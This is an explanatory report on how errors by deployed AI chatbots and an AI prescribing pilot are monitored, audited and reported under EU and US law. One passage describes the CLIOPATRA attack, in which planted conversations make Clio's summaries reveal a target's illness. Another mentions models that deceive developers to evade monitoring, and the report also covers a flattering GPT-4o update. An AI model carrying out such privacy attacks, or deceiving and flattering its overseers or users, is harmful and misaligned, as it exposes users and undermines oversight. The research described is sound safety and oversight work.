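On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments to adults. Patients answer health questions and scan their faces with a phone. The system can choose only from approved skin treatments and does not cover severe acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500, and then checks a weekly sample.

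If there were no failures in the first 100 patients, the rule of three would put the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate at about 3%. With none in the first 500, the limit would be about 0.6%. That may be low enough for a cream that rarely does anything worse than irritate the skin, but it would be too high for advice to people on warfarin.

According to the company's own description, reported in ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), two physicians independently review each of the first 100 cases. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. These are real stage gates, and the state makes the final decision, whereas most decisions about chatbots are left to the company.

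If physicians disagreed with 10% of the system's decisions overall, it would have only about a 6% chance of reaching the target of 95% agreement in 100 cases, so the target should stop a clearly bad system. But a system that just met the target would give 5% of patients a prescription that a physician would not have chosen. In the first stage, physicians can correct these prescriptions before patients get them. In the second stage, physicians review cases at least weekly according to ABC News, or daily according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), and some patients may already be using the treatment by then.

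A treatment that occasionally causes serious harm can still pass the ban on serious adverse events. If it seriously harmed one patient in 500, there would be an 82% chance of seeing no such harm in the first 100 patients and a 37% chance of seeing none in the first 500. A company is therefore more likely to pass if it tests fewer people, so the rule makes sense only with a minimum number of patients.

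Utah set targets for Legion, a company whose AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric medicines. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, physicians must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions, which they review before the prescription goes out, and more than 99% of the next 1,000. The state had earlier agreed to stages of the same size for Doctronic, whose AI renews nearly 200 common medicines. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists what Doctronic will measure, such as agreement with physicians and, in the last stage, customer satisfaction, but gives no pass mark.

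After the second stage, Nolla's physicians will check 10% of prescriptions each month, according to ABC News, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system passed to a clinician. A percentage is a poor way to set sample size, because the strength of the evidence depends on the number of cases checked. If Nolla wrote 200 prescriptions in a month, physicians would check 20, and if they found no failures, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as about 14%. With 20,000 prescriptions, they would check 2,000, and the same result would lower that limit to 0.15%. A fixed minimum number of checks would protect patients better while the service is small. It would also suit a large chatbot provider, which could never have experts read 10% of its conversations but could pay them to read several thousand a week.

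### What larger stages cannot fix

A slow harm takes as long to appear in a large trial as in a small one. Nolla's second stage can end after eight weeks, and someone who joins in the last week will have used the treatment for only a few days. Likewise, a chatbot provider could check a million conversations in one day and learn nothing about tenancy disputes that will start next year. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found no harm to ask how long the researchers followed the patients and how thoroughly they looked for harm.

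Early users may also differ from later ones. Hammad and colleagues note that people who volunteer for a drug study may be more health-conscious than others, have more advanced disease, or have had no success with other treatments. Nolla's first patients are adults who chose to download an app, but its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, hopes eventually to treat patients from the age of 13, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. Results from the adults would be weak evidence of how a 13-year-old would fill in the questionnaire.

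A chatbot's error rate can change between stages because later users ask different questions. Suppose a model gets 0.5% of coding questions and 3% of medical questions wrong. If 80% of early users' questions are about code and the rest are medical, the error rate is 1%. If only 40% of later users' questions are about code, it rises to 2%, although the model has not changed. Adding more early users with the same mix of questions would only make the 1% estimate more precise. The provider can correct for a known difference by weighting each subject's error rate by its share of ordinary use. It can avoid many unknown differences by giving the new version to randomly chosen users instead of volunteers.

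Finally, the rule of three covers only failures that reviewers can recognise. Nolla's physicians review information that patients supplied through the app. If a patient forgets to mention that she is pregnant, the system may prescribe something unsuitable and the reviewing physician may approve it. The reviewers may also be too lenient. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that Fadul, one of the physicians overseeing the pilot, also advises the company. If reviewers catch only half of the failures, the true failure rate after 500 clean cases could plausibly be as high as 1.2%, rather than 0.6%. If they never catch a certain kind of failure, even a million clean cases put no upper limit on its rate.

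## How can errors that nobody reports be found after release?

After release, the provider can examine real conversations, including the one in which a man taking warfarin gave a dangerous answer a thumbs-up. His conversation looks just like the millions in which the chatbot was right, so to find it, somebody has to check answers that nobody complained about.

### Random samples checked by experts

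The most direct way to find unreported errors is to audit a random sample of conversations. The provider removes identifying details and pays experts to check the answers. Pharmacists might check answers about medicines against a standard reference, and housing lawyers might check answers about tenancies. Because the sample is random, the error rate they find is a fair estimate of the rate in all conversations of that kind.

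Experts waste much of their time if they review a random sample of conversations on all subjects. Suppose one conversation in 200 is about combining medicines, and 2% of those contain a dangerous answer. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would include about 50 on the subject, and probably only one of those would contain a dangerous answer. If the provider drew 2,000 conversations from that subject alone, pharmacists should find about 40 with dangerous answers.

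An audit can also show what share of errors users report. If experts find 100 errors in 5,000 answers and users had reported four of them, the reporting rate is 4%. Repeating the audit every few months would show whether that rate is changing. Medical researchers estimated the under-reporting of drug reactions in much the same way.

Experts reviewing a conversation can judge only what it contains. If a man taking warfarin asks about ibuprofen for a sore knee without mentioning the warfarin, a pharmacist might well approve the answer. The conversation also doesn't show whether he took the ibuprofen.

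Audits require strangers to read private conversations. *Clio*, a paper from Anthropic (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), gives both this and the distress that some conversations could cause reviewers as reasons to avoid human review. Removing names does not fully protect privacy, because a rare illness and a small town may be enough to identify someone. A provider could ask users for permission and show the expert only the question, the answer and the relevant medical facts. But people who give permission may ask less sensitive questions than people who refuse, so the audit could miss errors about subjects such as abortion or addiction.

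### What providers count and publish

An AI grader can label far more conversations than experts can read, without anyone at the company seeing them. A provider could run one on every conversation about medicines and send only the flagged answers to a pharmacist. But graders make mistakes, and they count only what their instructions describe.

Providers publish some of what they learn from users' conversations. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and published this alongside its figure for possible psychosis or mania. That is about 1.2 million people if 800 million use ChatGPT in a week. OpenAI warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement could change the figures considerably.

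Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations with Claude from one week. About 5.75% of conversations in the United States touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. People asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01%, and broke Anthropic's election rules in about 0.002%. Even if all 250,000 conversations were American, 0.002% would be only five, so a rise to ten the following week could easily be chance.

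These percentages describe users and their questions, so they would be the same even if Claude gave every voter the wrong deadline. Outsiders can ask how OpenAI defines signs of mania or how Anthropic chose its week, but they cannot repeat either count without access to the conversations. Providers could make such figures more useful by also publishing an error rate, along with how many answers were checked, who checked them and what counted as an error.

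### Clio and its successor

Anthropic's Clio summarises what large numbers of people use Claude for, without an employee reading their conversations. Suppose the man's question about ibuprofen is in the sample. Clio processes it in several steps:

1. A small AI model writes a short description, such as "asks whether two medicines can be taken together", and leaves out private details.
2. Clio converts each description into numbers that represent its meaning and groups similar descriptions together.
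3. It discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A larger model gives each remaining group a title and a short summary.
5. Another check removes summaries that contain private information.
6. Clio arranges the groups into broader categories, which analysts can explore on a map.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on nearly 20,000 invented conversations whose subjects they knew. Clio identified the categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for guessing. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a provider could afford to do it often.

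Clio can find patterns that are not visible in any single conversation. Anthropic used it to uncover a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, and banned them. Anthropic also used Clio to find subjects on which its safety classifiers, the AI models that flag dangerous conversations, flagged too many conversations or too few.

The warfarin error would be much harder to find this way. Clio's 94% accuracy is for sorting conversations by subject, and a group of conversations about combining medicines looks the same whether the answers are right or wrong. If only 20 people asked about a rare combination, Clio would probably merge their conversations into a larger group or discard them. For finding wrong answers, Clio may be most useful as a way to choose what to audit. If questions about a new weight-loss drug tripled in a month, for example, the provider could have pharmacists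 check a sample of the answers. That would need a separate procedure with its own privacy rules, because Anthropic says its employees can't see raw conversations through Clio.

Clio is now called Anthropic Insights, and a few outsiders have used it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three research groups designed their own studies but depended on Anthropic to collect the data and run the analysis. Stanford and Oxford each received results from about 250,000 conversations with Claude. METR, which evaluates AI models, received results from about as many sessions with Anthropic's coding tool, from before and after the release of a new model. Anthropic left out business customers and software developers' own applications, and its staff reviewed every group summary before sharing it.

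### Can a summary reveal a private conversation?

Tamkin and colleagues audited Clio's results from 5,000 conversations and found no summaries with private information. But ordinary conversations are a weak test of privacy, because the users aren't trying to extract other people's secrets.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. They ran it on a mixture of public chats and invented medical ones, and planted conversations designed to make the summaries reveal a target's illness. Knowing only the target's age, sex and one symptom, they recovered the illness in up to 65% of cases, and they were almost always right when they named one. The success rate fell when the copy analysed more conversations.

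Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, questioned how practical the attack would be, and said it was exploring better filters and tighter access. An outside audit during the 2026 pilot failed to identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues do not think the audit rules out the attack, because it did not cover an outsider who both plants conversations and knows how a study works. Publishing the summaries and giving more researchers access would make the attack more attractive.

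Their preferred remedy is a system with a mathematical guarantee that one person's conversation has little effect on the output. Tamkin and colleagues considered this difficult for detailed written summaries, but it is much easier for simple counts. A provider could report that pharmacists found 40 of 2,000 answers dangerous without quoting any conversation, so privacy is a weak argument against publishing error rates.

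### What happened to the user afterwards?

An audit can show that a user got a wrong answer, but follow-up is needed to learn whether the user was harmed, for example by bleeding. A provider could ask a random sample of users, two weeks after their conversations, what they did and what happened. With users' consent, researchers could also link the conversations to health records, much as drug regulators link prescriptions to hospital stays.

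Such a study would be a poor way to discover wrong answers. Suppose 0.2% of people taking warfarin have a serious bleed in a given month, and following the chatbot's wrong answer doubles that risk. If researchers knew who had followed it, they could detect the increase by comparing about 12,000 of those people with as many others. But suppose they knew only which version each person used, and the old version was always right while the new one misled 2% of its users. The risk would then be 0.2% in one group and 0.204% in the other, and the researchers would need nearly 20 million people in each group to detect the difference.

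Follow-up therefore works best once someone has found the wrong answers. The provider should then warn the man rather than wait to see whether he bleeds. It can still ask him whether he had already taken the ibuprofen, and asking everyone who received such answers would show how often people act on them. Some people will not reply, perhaps because they are in hospital, so researchers should compare the survey with records where they can.

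Providers have published very little about what happens to their users later. Clio cannot provide this information, because Anthropic designed it never to analyse the behaviour of a specific person.

### Donated ChatGPT histories

Researchers can study ChatGPT conversations without the provider's cooperation, because users can download their conversations and share them. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) recruited 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a website that pays people for small online jobs. Participants gave their age and gender, and uploaded their full chat histories after a program on their own computers removed names and email addresses.

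The histories contained 202,590 conversations from December 2022 to February 2026, of which 15,555 were about health. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored ChatGPT's answers from 1 (most dangerous) to 7 (safest), and each conversation received the score of its worst answer. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella counted a score of 3 or below as high-risk.

About one in five health conversations was high-risk, with the share ranging from 20.6% in Nigeria to 26.3% in Pakistan. It was 33–48% when people asked about their symptoms or a medical condition, and 8–12% when they asked for general health information. More than half of the users who asked about health had at least one high-risk conversation.

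A high-risk conversation does not necessarily contain bad advice. One of the researchers read 128 high-risk conversations and found incorrect or harmful advice, including missing safety warnings, in 61 of them. In 56, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to a professional or played down the urgency. It advised one parent against tuberculosis screening for an infant who had been exposed to the disease, and it gave another user only harmless explanations for chest pain during exertion, which can be a sign of heart disease. Neither user could be expected to spot the problem.

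### The same answer with the user's history

Gemini then scored some of the answers again, this time using a profile of the user compiled from earlier conversations. This was possible for 5,657 conversations from 427 people who had previously revealed something relevant to their health.

| Country | High-risk without the user's history | High-risk with the user's history | Increase in percentage points |
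| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India | 29.3% | 44.4% | 15.1 |
| Brazil | 26.1% | 42.7% | 16.6 |
| Nigeria | 38.3% | 51.8% | 13.5 |
| Pakistan | 36.5% | 51.1% | 14.6 |

About a quarter of the conversations that had seemed low-risk became high-risk when the user's history was considered. In one, ChatGPT recommended heavy lifting to someone in India who wanted to tone their muscles. Gemini first gave this a 6, but lowered it to 1 because the user had had surgery on the small intestine and could get a hernia. An expert who saw only the exercise conversation would probably have approved the advice too. An audit of medical answers should therefore include relevant facts from the user's earlier conversations, although this makes the privacy problem worse.

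The size of the increase is uncertain. In the second scoring, Gemini had to look for the user's vulnerabilities and could lower the score by a point if it found several. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella answer that its ratings of likelihood of harm, severity and safeguards also got worse, although those scales had not changed. But Gemini gave those ratings after searching for vulnerabilities. A fairer test would also score each answer with a stranger's profile, to see how much the scores fell when the details were irrelevant. ChatGPT may also have lacked access to some of the earlier conversations when it answered.

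### Did newer models give safer advice?

The share of high-risk conversations rose from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2:

| Country | GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India | 10.9% | 28.9% | 13.8% |
| Brazil | 6.2% | 34.6% | 29.7% |
| Nigeria | 4.6% | 30.4% | 10.0% |
| Pakistan | 22.2% | 37.1% | 23.7% |

The improvement with GPT-5.2 was clear only in India and Nigeria, and the figures for that model come from 30 to 282 conversations per country. GPT-4o and GPT-5, which came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.1, had similar rates to each other.

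People may have brought harder questions to the newer models. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found the same pattern after adjusting for type of question and country. They also found that among 240 people who had asked both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 about health, 19.0% of their conversations with GPT-5 were high-risk, compared with 27.8% with GPT-5.1.

Longer conversations could explain part of the rise, because each conversation gets the score of its worst answer and a longer one has more chances to score badly. If every answer had a 5% chance of being high-risk, about 10% of conversations with two answers would be high-risk, but about 26% of those with six. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suggest that newer models may hold longer conversations. They claim only that risk did not decline as OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT, which is a reasonable reading of their data. A rate per answer would separate the effect of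 longer conversations from that of riskier answers.

The participants were paid volunteers, and in India and Pakistan they were mostly young and male, so the percentages do not describe those countries' ChatGPT users as a whole. An AI model scored the answers. The study checked some of the answers it flagged but did not measure how many bad answers the model missed. Most importantly, the scores measure risk, and nobody knows how many of these people came to harm.

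Even so, researchers can learn things from donated histories that they cannot learn from a single test question, and they can collect the histories without asking OpenAI. People who donate also expose others, such as a child or partner whose illness they discussed. Researchers could reduce this by letting donors delete conversations before uploading, but serious errors might be most common in the deleted conversations.

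### Outsiders who ask the questions themselves

An outside tester can catch errors that ordinary users would believe by asking a chatbot questions with known answers and checking the replies. Voting rules suit this method because they have official answers, which differ between states and change between elections.

de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, tested six models in June 2026 for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. They wrote complete answers to 15 questions for each of ten states, using official sources, before analysts judged the models' replies. In English, 12% of replies were outdated or inaccurate, and another 16% left out something a voter might need. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave Election Day as 4 November, a day late. A voter who trusted it would have discovered the error when it was too late to vote. In Spanish, the share of outdated or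 inaccurate replies rose to 18%.

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a larger test of seven AI products, including chatbots and Google's AI search features. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that the questions came from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so they resembled what people search for. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% of answers, the problem could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. The share of outdated or inaccurate answers was about a third for Claude, a quarter for Copilot and a tenth for ChatGPT.

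Anthropic disputed whether the test reflected the Claude that voters use. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (November 2026), the company said some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had got similar results on the website. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

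An outside test could make a public chatbot look worse than it is by leaving out some of its features. This can happen when testers send questions to the model through a developer interface, because the public website may add standing instructions, filters, web search or a notice that directs voters to an official source. Anthropic explains in an update on its election safeguards that Claude does not automatically know about recent events but can find current information when web search is on. Anthropic used more than 600 versions of election questions to test whether Claude would start a search.

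De la Fuente and colleagues' tests had a similar limitation. The researchers turned web search on, but reached five of the six models through developer interfaces, which they acknowledge may lack the safeguards in the public apps. They tested Meta's chatbot by hand, using new accounts with no links to existing ones. Real users have past conversations and saved preferences, which can also change an answer.

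A small test could settle much of the dispute by putting the same questions to Claude through the developer interface and the website on the same day. If Claude got 33% wrong through the developer interface and 15% wrong on the website, about 85 independent questions per route would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Publishing every question and answer would let Anthropic and the nonprofit see which setting caused the difference. Providers could help by giving testers accounts that behave exactly like a new user's and don't identify them to the model as testers.

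### Different tests, different error rates

The error rate found by an outside test also depends heavily on what the test counts. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI of four chatbots. Nearly 36% of their answers about elections contained a factual error, but 90% failed when the study also counted bias and poor choice of sources. The 90% is not comparable with Gardner's 13.9%, which covers only facts about voting.

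States United's *AI and Elections* found that ChatGPT and Google's AI gave inconsistent answers to common questions from voters, even though accuracy was improving. Asking each question only once, as de la Fuente and colleagues did, cannot measure this inconsistency. Repeating the questions can also reveal unannounced changes by a provider. Before the 2024 election, researchers at MIT put 12,000 questions to a dozen models almost every day and collected more than 16 million responses, according to Fortune (2025). Testers using this approach could notice within a day if the share of correct answers about deadlines suddenly fell.

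Testers cannot use these tests to estimate how many voters a chatbot misled, because they do not know how many people asked each question. A provider has those counts and could multiply them by the error rates the testers found. If 500,000 people asked ChatGPT about postal voting in a week and 5% of the answers could make someone miss a deadline, about 25,000 people would have received such an answer.

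### What practitioners say is missing

Even people who monitor AI systems for a living lack agreed methods for much of this work. For the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. They divide monitoring into six kinds. The examples here apply them to a chatbot:

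| Kind of monitoring | What it asks | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Do errors about medicines increase after an update? |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its computers and software? | Does web search fail at busy times? |
| Human factors | Is the system clear to people and of good quality? | Do users understand when an answer is uncertain? |
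| Security | Can it resist attacks and misuse? | Can someone plant false advice on a page that it searches? |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | Does the provider handle health information lawfully? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it help people to flourish? | Do tenants give up good legal cases because of its advice? |

A single failure can fall into more than one category. A failed web search is an operational fault, but it can also lead the model to give a voter a wrong date from memory. An engineer watching for slow responses might miss the fault, because answering from memory can be faster than searching.

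Practitioners named gaps in every category. They struggle to detect gradual changes in a system's behaviour, to keep usable logs when the parts of a system run in different places, and to recognise deception by a model. They also lack good ways to measure how people and AI influence each other over time, or whether a system benefits its users. Complicated regulations and a shortage of qualified staff make monitoring harder.

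Practitioners disagree about how often to monitor, how much to automate, and how to get information from users without burdening them. They repeatedly asked for guidance on monitoring incidents and on field studies, which examine a system in real use. They also said that organisations share too little information about their data, their model components and the incidents they find. Without this sharing, a provider that discovered the warfarin error in an audit could correct its own chatbot while a competitor's chatbot kept giving the same advice.

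## What must be reported, and who can order a withdrawal?

A provider that finds the warfarin error in an audit before it has hurt anyone can usually correct it without telling any authority, because most reporting duties start only when someone has suffered serious harm and the provider knows or suspects that its model contributed.

### Two sets of duties in Europe

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, such as ChatGPT, and for the general-purpose models inside them. The most detailed monitoring duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 72, providers of these systems must follow a written plan to collect and analyse performance data throughout each system's lifetime. Under Article 73, they must report serious incidents to the national authorities, normally within 15 days.

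Under the AI Act, a serious incident is a fault that directly or indirectly leads to a death, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to health, property or the environment (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions and advertising. A general chatbot that people happen to ask about medicines is usually not high-risk, so Articles 72 and 73 would not apply to the man's question about ibuprofen.

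Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. A model is presumed to belong to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The provider of such a model must assess and reduce risks on a European scale and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. A separate Code of Practice, not Article 55, sets deadlines in days and explains how to monitor a model.

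### Monitoring under the Code of Practice

The Commission published the Code in July 2025. It is voluntary, but providers that sign it can use it to show they comply with the Act. A provider that does not follow the Code has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the Code on the most capable models. Its Measure 3.5 requires providers to gather information after release about a model's capabilities, tendencies and effects, including in their own products. Some of the 11 example methods it lists, such as user feedback, anonymous reporting channels and rewards for finding bugs, depend on outsiders noticing a problem, while others, such as analysing logs in ways that protect privacy, do not. A provider could probably satisfy the measure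 without asking a pharmacist to check a random sample of answers.

This monitoring is mainly meant to find out whether a systemic risk has become unacceptable. Providers must always assess the same four risks that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers, including cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They must also consider others, such as risks to public mental health. The Code lists a tendency to hallucinate as a possible source of risk, so ordinary wrong answers matter under it only if they could add up to a systemic risk.

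Measure 3.5 also gives outside evaluators more access than most researchers have now. A provider must give an adequate number of them free access to the model's most capable version, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the model's written reasoning, if available. It may not train on their tests without permission, and it may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. It normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Models at least as safe as one the provider has already assessed are exempt.

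A group of doctors could use this access to test a model's advice on drug interactions and publish the results, if the company accepted their application. But they could not find out how many people had received a dangerous answer, because the Code does not give evaluators access to users' conversations.

### Deadlines of 2 to 15 days

Providers that sign the Code must send the AI Office a first report within these limits:

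| What the model contributed to | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The provider must report the harm if it reasonably suspects, even without proof, that its model caused it. Its first report describes the harm, the events that led to it and the model's part in them. It must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. A final report, due within 60 days of the resolution, adds an analysis of the causes and any related pattern the provider has found, such as a series of near misses.

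The deadline runs from the day the provider learns that its model was involved. Providers must look for incidents in police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and must tell users where to report them. But these sources mostly describe harms that somebody has already linked to a chatbot. If the man on warfarin goes to hospital with a serious bleed and nobody mentions his conversation, the 15-day period never starts.

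A provider that audits more conversations and follows up with more users will have more to report, which gives providers a reason not to look for problems. The Code reduces this disincentive slightly by not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but claimants' lawyers might still use its contents against the provider.

### What did the Digital Omnibus change?

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems but not those for general-purpose models:

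| Rules | Original date | Current date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-risk systems in fields such as employment and education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Commission template for the Article 72 monitoring plan | 2 February 2026 | 2 September 2027 |
| Duties for general-purpose models, including Article 55 | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
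| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The Omnibus did not postpone Articles 72 and 73 by name, so they have formally applied since 2 August 2026. However, the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, the two articles appear to have little practical effect.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand a provider's documents, test its model, and ask it to reduce a systemic risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

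The Omnibus also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model. This would include ChatGPT, so OpenAI would deal with one European authority about both the chatbot and the model behind it.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They have 15 days, or 24 hours in the most urgent cases, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

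California's reporting threshold is much higher than Europe's. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the law covers catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, committing a serious crime on its own or escaping its developer's control. Smaller harms must be reported in a few cases, for example if a developer loses control of a model and someone is injured. Developers may also have to report that a model deceived them to evade monitoring, even if no one has been hurt, if this substantially raises the risk of a catastrophe.

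Large developers must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The public can report incidents through the same confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

Outsiders cannot yet tell how many reports the state has received. According to CalMatters (2025), the reports are exempt from public records requests, and the versions legislators see may leave out what companies call trade secrets. The first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027. In February 2026 a watchdog group, The Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that its own safety framework required. OpenAI said it had complied.

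New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. She requested amendments to bring it closer to California's law, as MultiState (2025) had thought she might. One difference is that developers will have 72 hours to report an incident in New York, compared with 15 days in California.

### Companion chatbots

Both states also have laws on companion chatbots, which can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a published procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires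 a similar procedure and regular reminders for users of all ages.

California's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so it may cover ChatGPT as well as products that companies advertise as friends or partners. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to a crisis service.

The number of crisis referrals will be difficult to interpret because it could rise if more users are in distress, if the chatbot gets better at recognising distress, or if more people use it. It also leaves out the most important failures. A fault like the missing crisis banner in the test of ChatGPT Health would lower the number, and the operator would appear to have fewer users in crisis.

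### Three test cases

Suppose a chatbot tells a student that a dangerous dose of a painkiller is safe, and he takes it and dies. Under the EU's Code, the provider would have 10 days to report the death to the AI Office. The deadline applies to "a death of a person", even though the Code is about systemic risks and the provider might argue that one overdose is not systemic. In California and New York, the provider would not have to report the death as a critical safety incident, because one death is far below the threshold and the provider did not lose control of the model.

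The provider would probably learn of the death only if the student's family found the conversation and then complained, sued or spoke to a journalist. If nobody can unlock the student's phone, his death may look like any other overdose. The *New York Times* reporters who found nearly 50 mental health crises among ChatGPT users had to look for them.

Suppose a chatbot uses an out-of-date tax allowance, and 40,000 people each lose $60. The total is $2.4 million, but no one has suffered serious harm, and the EU's Code has no rule for adding small losses together. Even if 20 million people lost $60 each, or $1.2 billion in all, California would not require a report, because the loss did not result from the kind of incident its law covers. Some users might hear from the tax office months later, but the provider could find the error much sooner by having tax advisers check a random sample of answers.

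The third case is a model that flatters everyone. Flattery alone is not an incident under any of these laws, but the EU's 15-day deadline would apply if it contributed to serious harm to a user's mental health. The Code defines harmful manipulation as involving a "strategic distortion" of beliefs or behaviour, which fits a propaganda campaign better than a chatbot that flatters its users.

The Code might still require the provider to act before releasing the flattering version. Each provider gives the AI Office a report explaining why its model's risks are acceptable. If a change in the model's behaviour seriously weakens that explanation, the provider must update the report before releasing the change. But the provider would first have to test for flattery, which OpenAI did not do before releasing the GPT-4o update that it later rolled back.

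| Case | Report to the EU's AI Office | Incident report in California or New York | How the provider would probably learn of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fatal overdose after advice | Within 10 days | No | From the family, a lawsuit or a journalist |
| Thousands of slightly wrong tax answers | Probably not | No | From an expert audit |
| A model that flatters everyone | Only if it contributes to serious harm | No | From its own tests or public complaints |

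### Should Britain's Yellow Card cover chatbots?

In Britain, patients and professionals can report suspected side effects of medicines and faults in medical devices through the Yellow Card scheme. The medicines regulator, the MHRA, runs it. One proposal would extend the scheme to mental-health harms from AI.

The Yellow Card scheme already covers some chatbots. An app that claims to diagnose, treat or manage a mental health condition can be a medical device, and users can report harm or distress from it, according to NCPS's *MHRA issues new guidance for people using mental health apps and technologies*. The MHRA's *Report on adverse event (AE) reporting in digital mental health technologies* includes failures of AI therapy chatbots among its examples of serious incidents. The regulator has also edited the Yellow Card website to make it clearer that people can report problems with this technology.

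But many mental health apps are not medical devices, because their makers sell them as wellbeing or lifestyle products. A general chatbot such as ChatGPT usually falls outside the rules too, even if someone regularly talks to it about suicide. Extending the scheme would base reporting on what happened to the user instead of what the company claimed about its product.

The extension could help most with harms that a professional can recognise. A psychiatrist who admits a patient with delusions may learn that the patient has discussed them with a chatbot for weeks, while the provider sees only frequent use. Reports from several hospitals could reveal a pattern that no single doctor would notice. To be useful, a report would need to name the product and say roughly when the patient used it, so that the provider could identify the version.

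The reports would have the same weaknesses as reports about medicines. They would do little about the warfarin error unless the doctor treating the bleed thought to ask whether a chatbot had advised the patient.

### How Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went offline

No US agency has a specific power to order the withdrawal of a general chatbot for giving wrong answers. Courts can order a company to stop an unlawful practice, but that usually takes time. In June 2026, however, the US government used export controls to take two models off the market within hours.

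Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) reports that the company received an order at 5:21pm on 12 June to stop all foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, including those in the United States and on its own staff. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 only three days earlier. It disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying, while its other models stayed available. *Claude Fable 5 Update* (2026) reports the company as saying that filtering users by nationality was technically unworkable.

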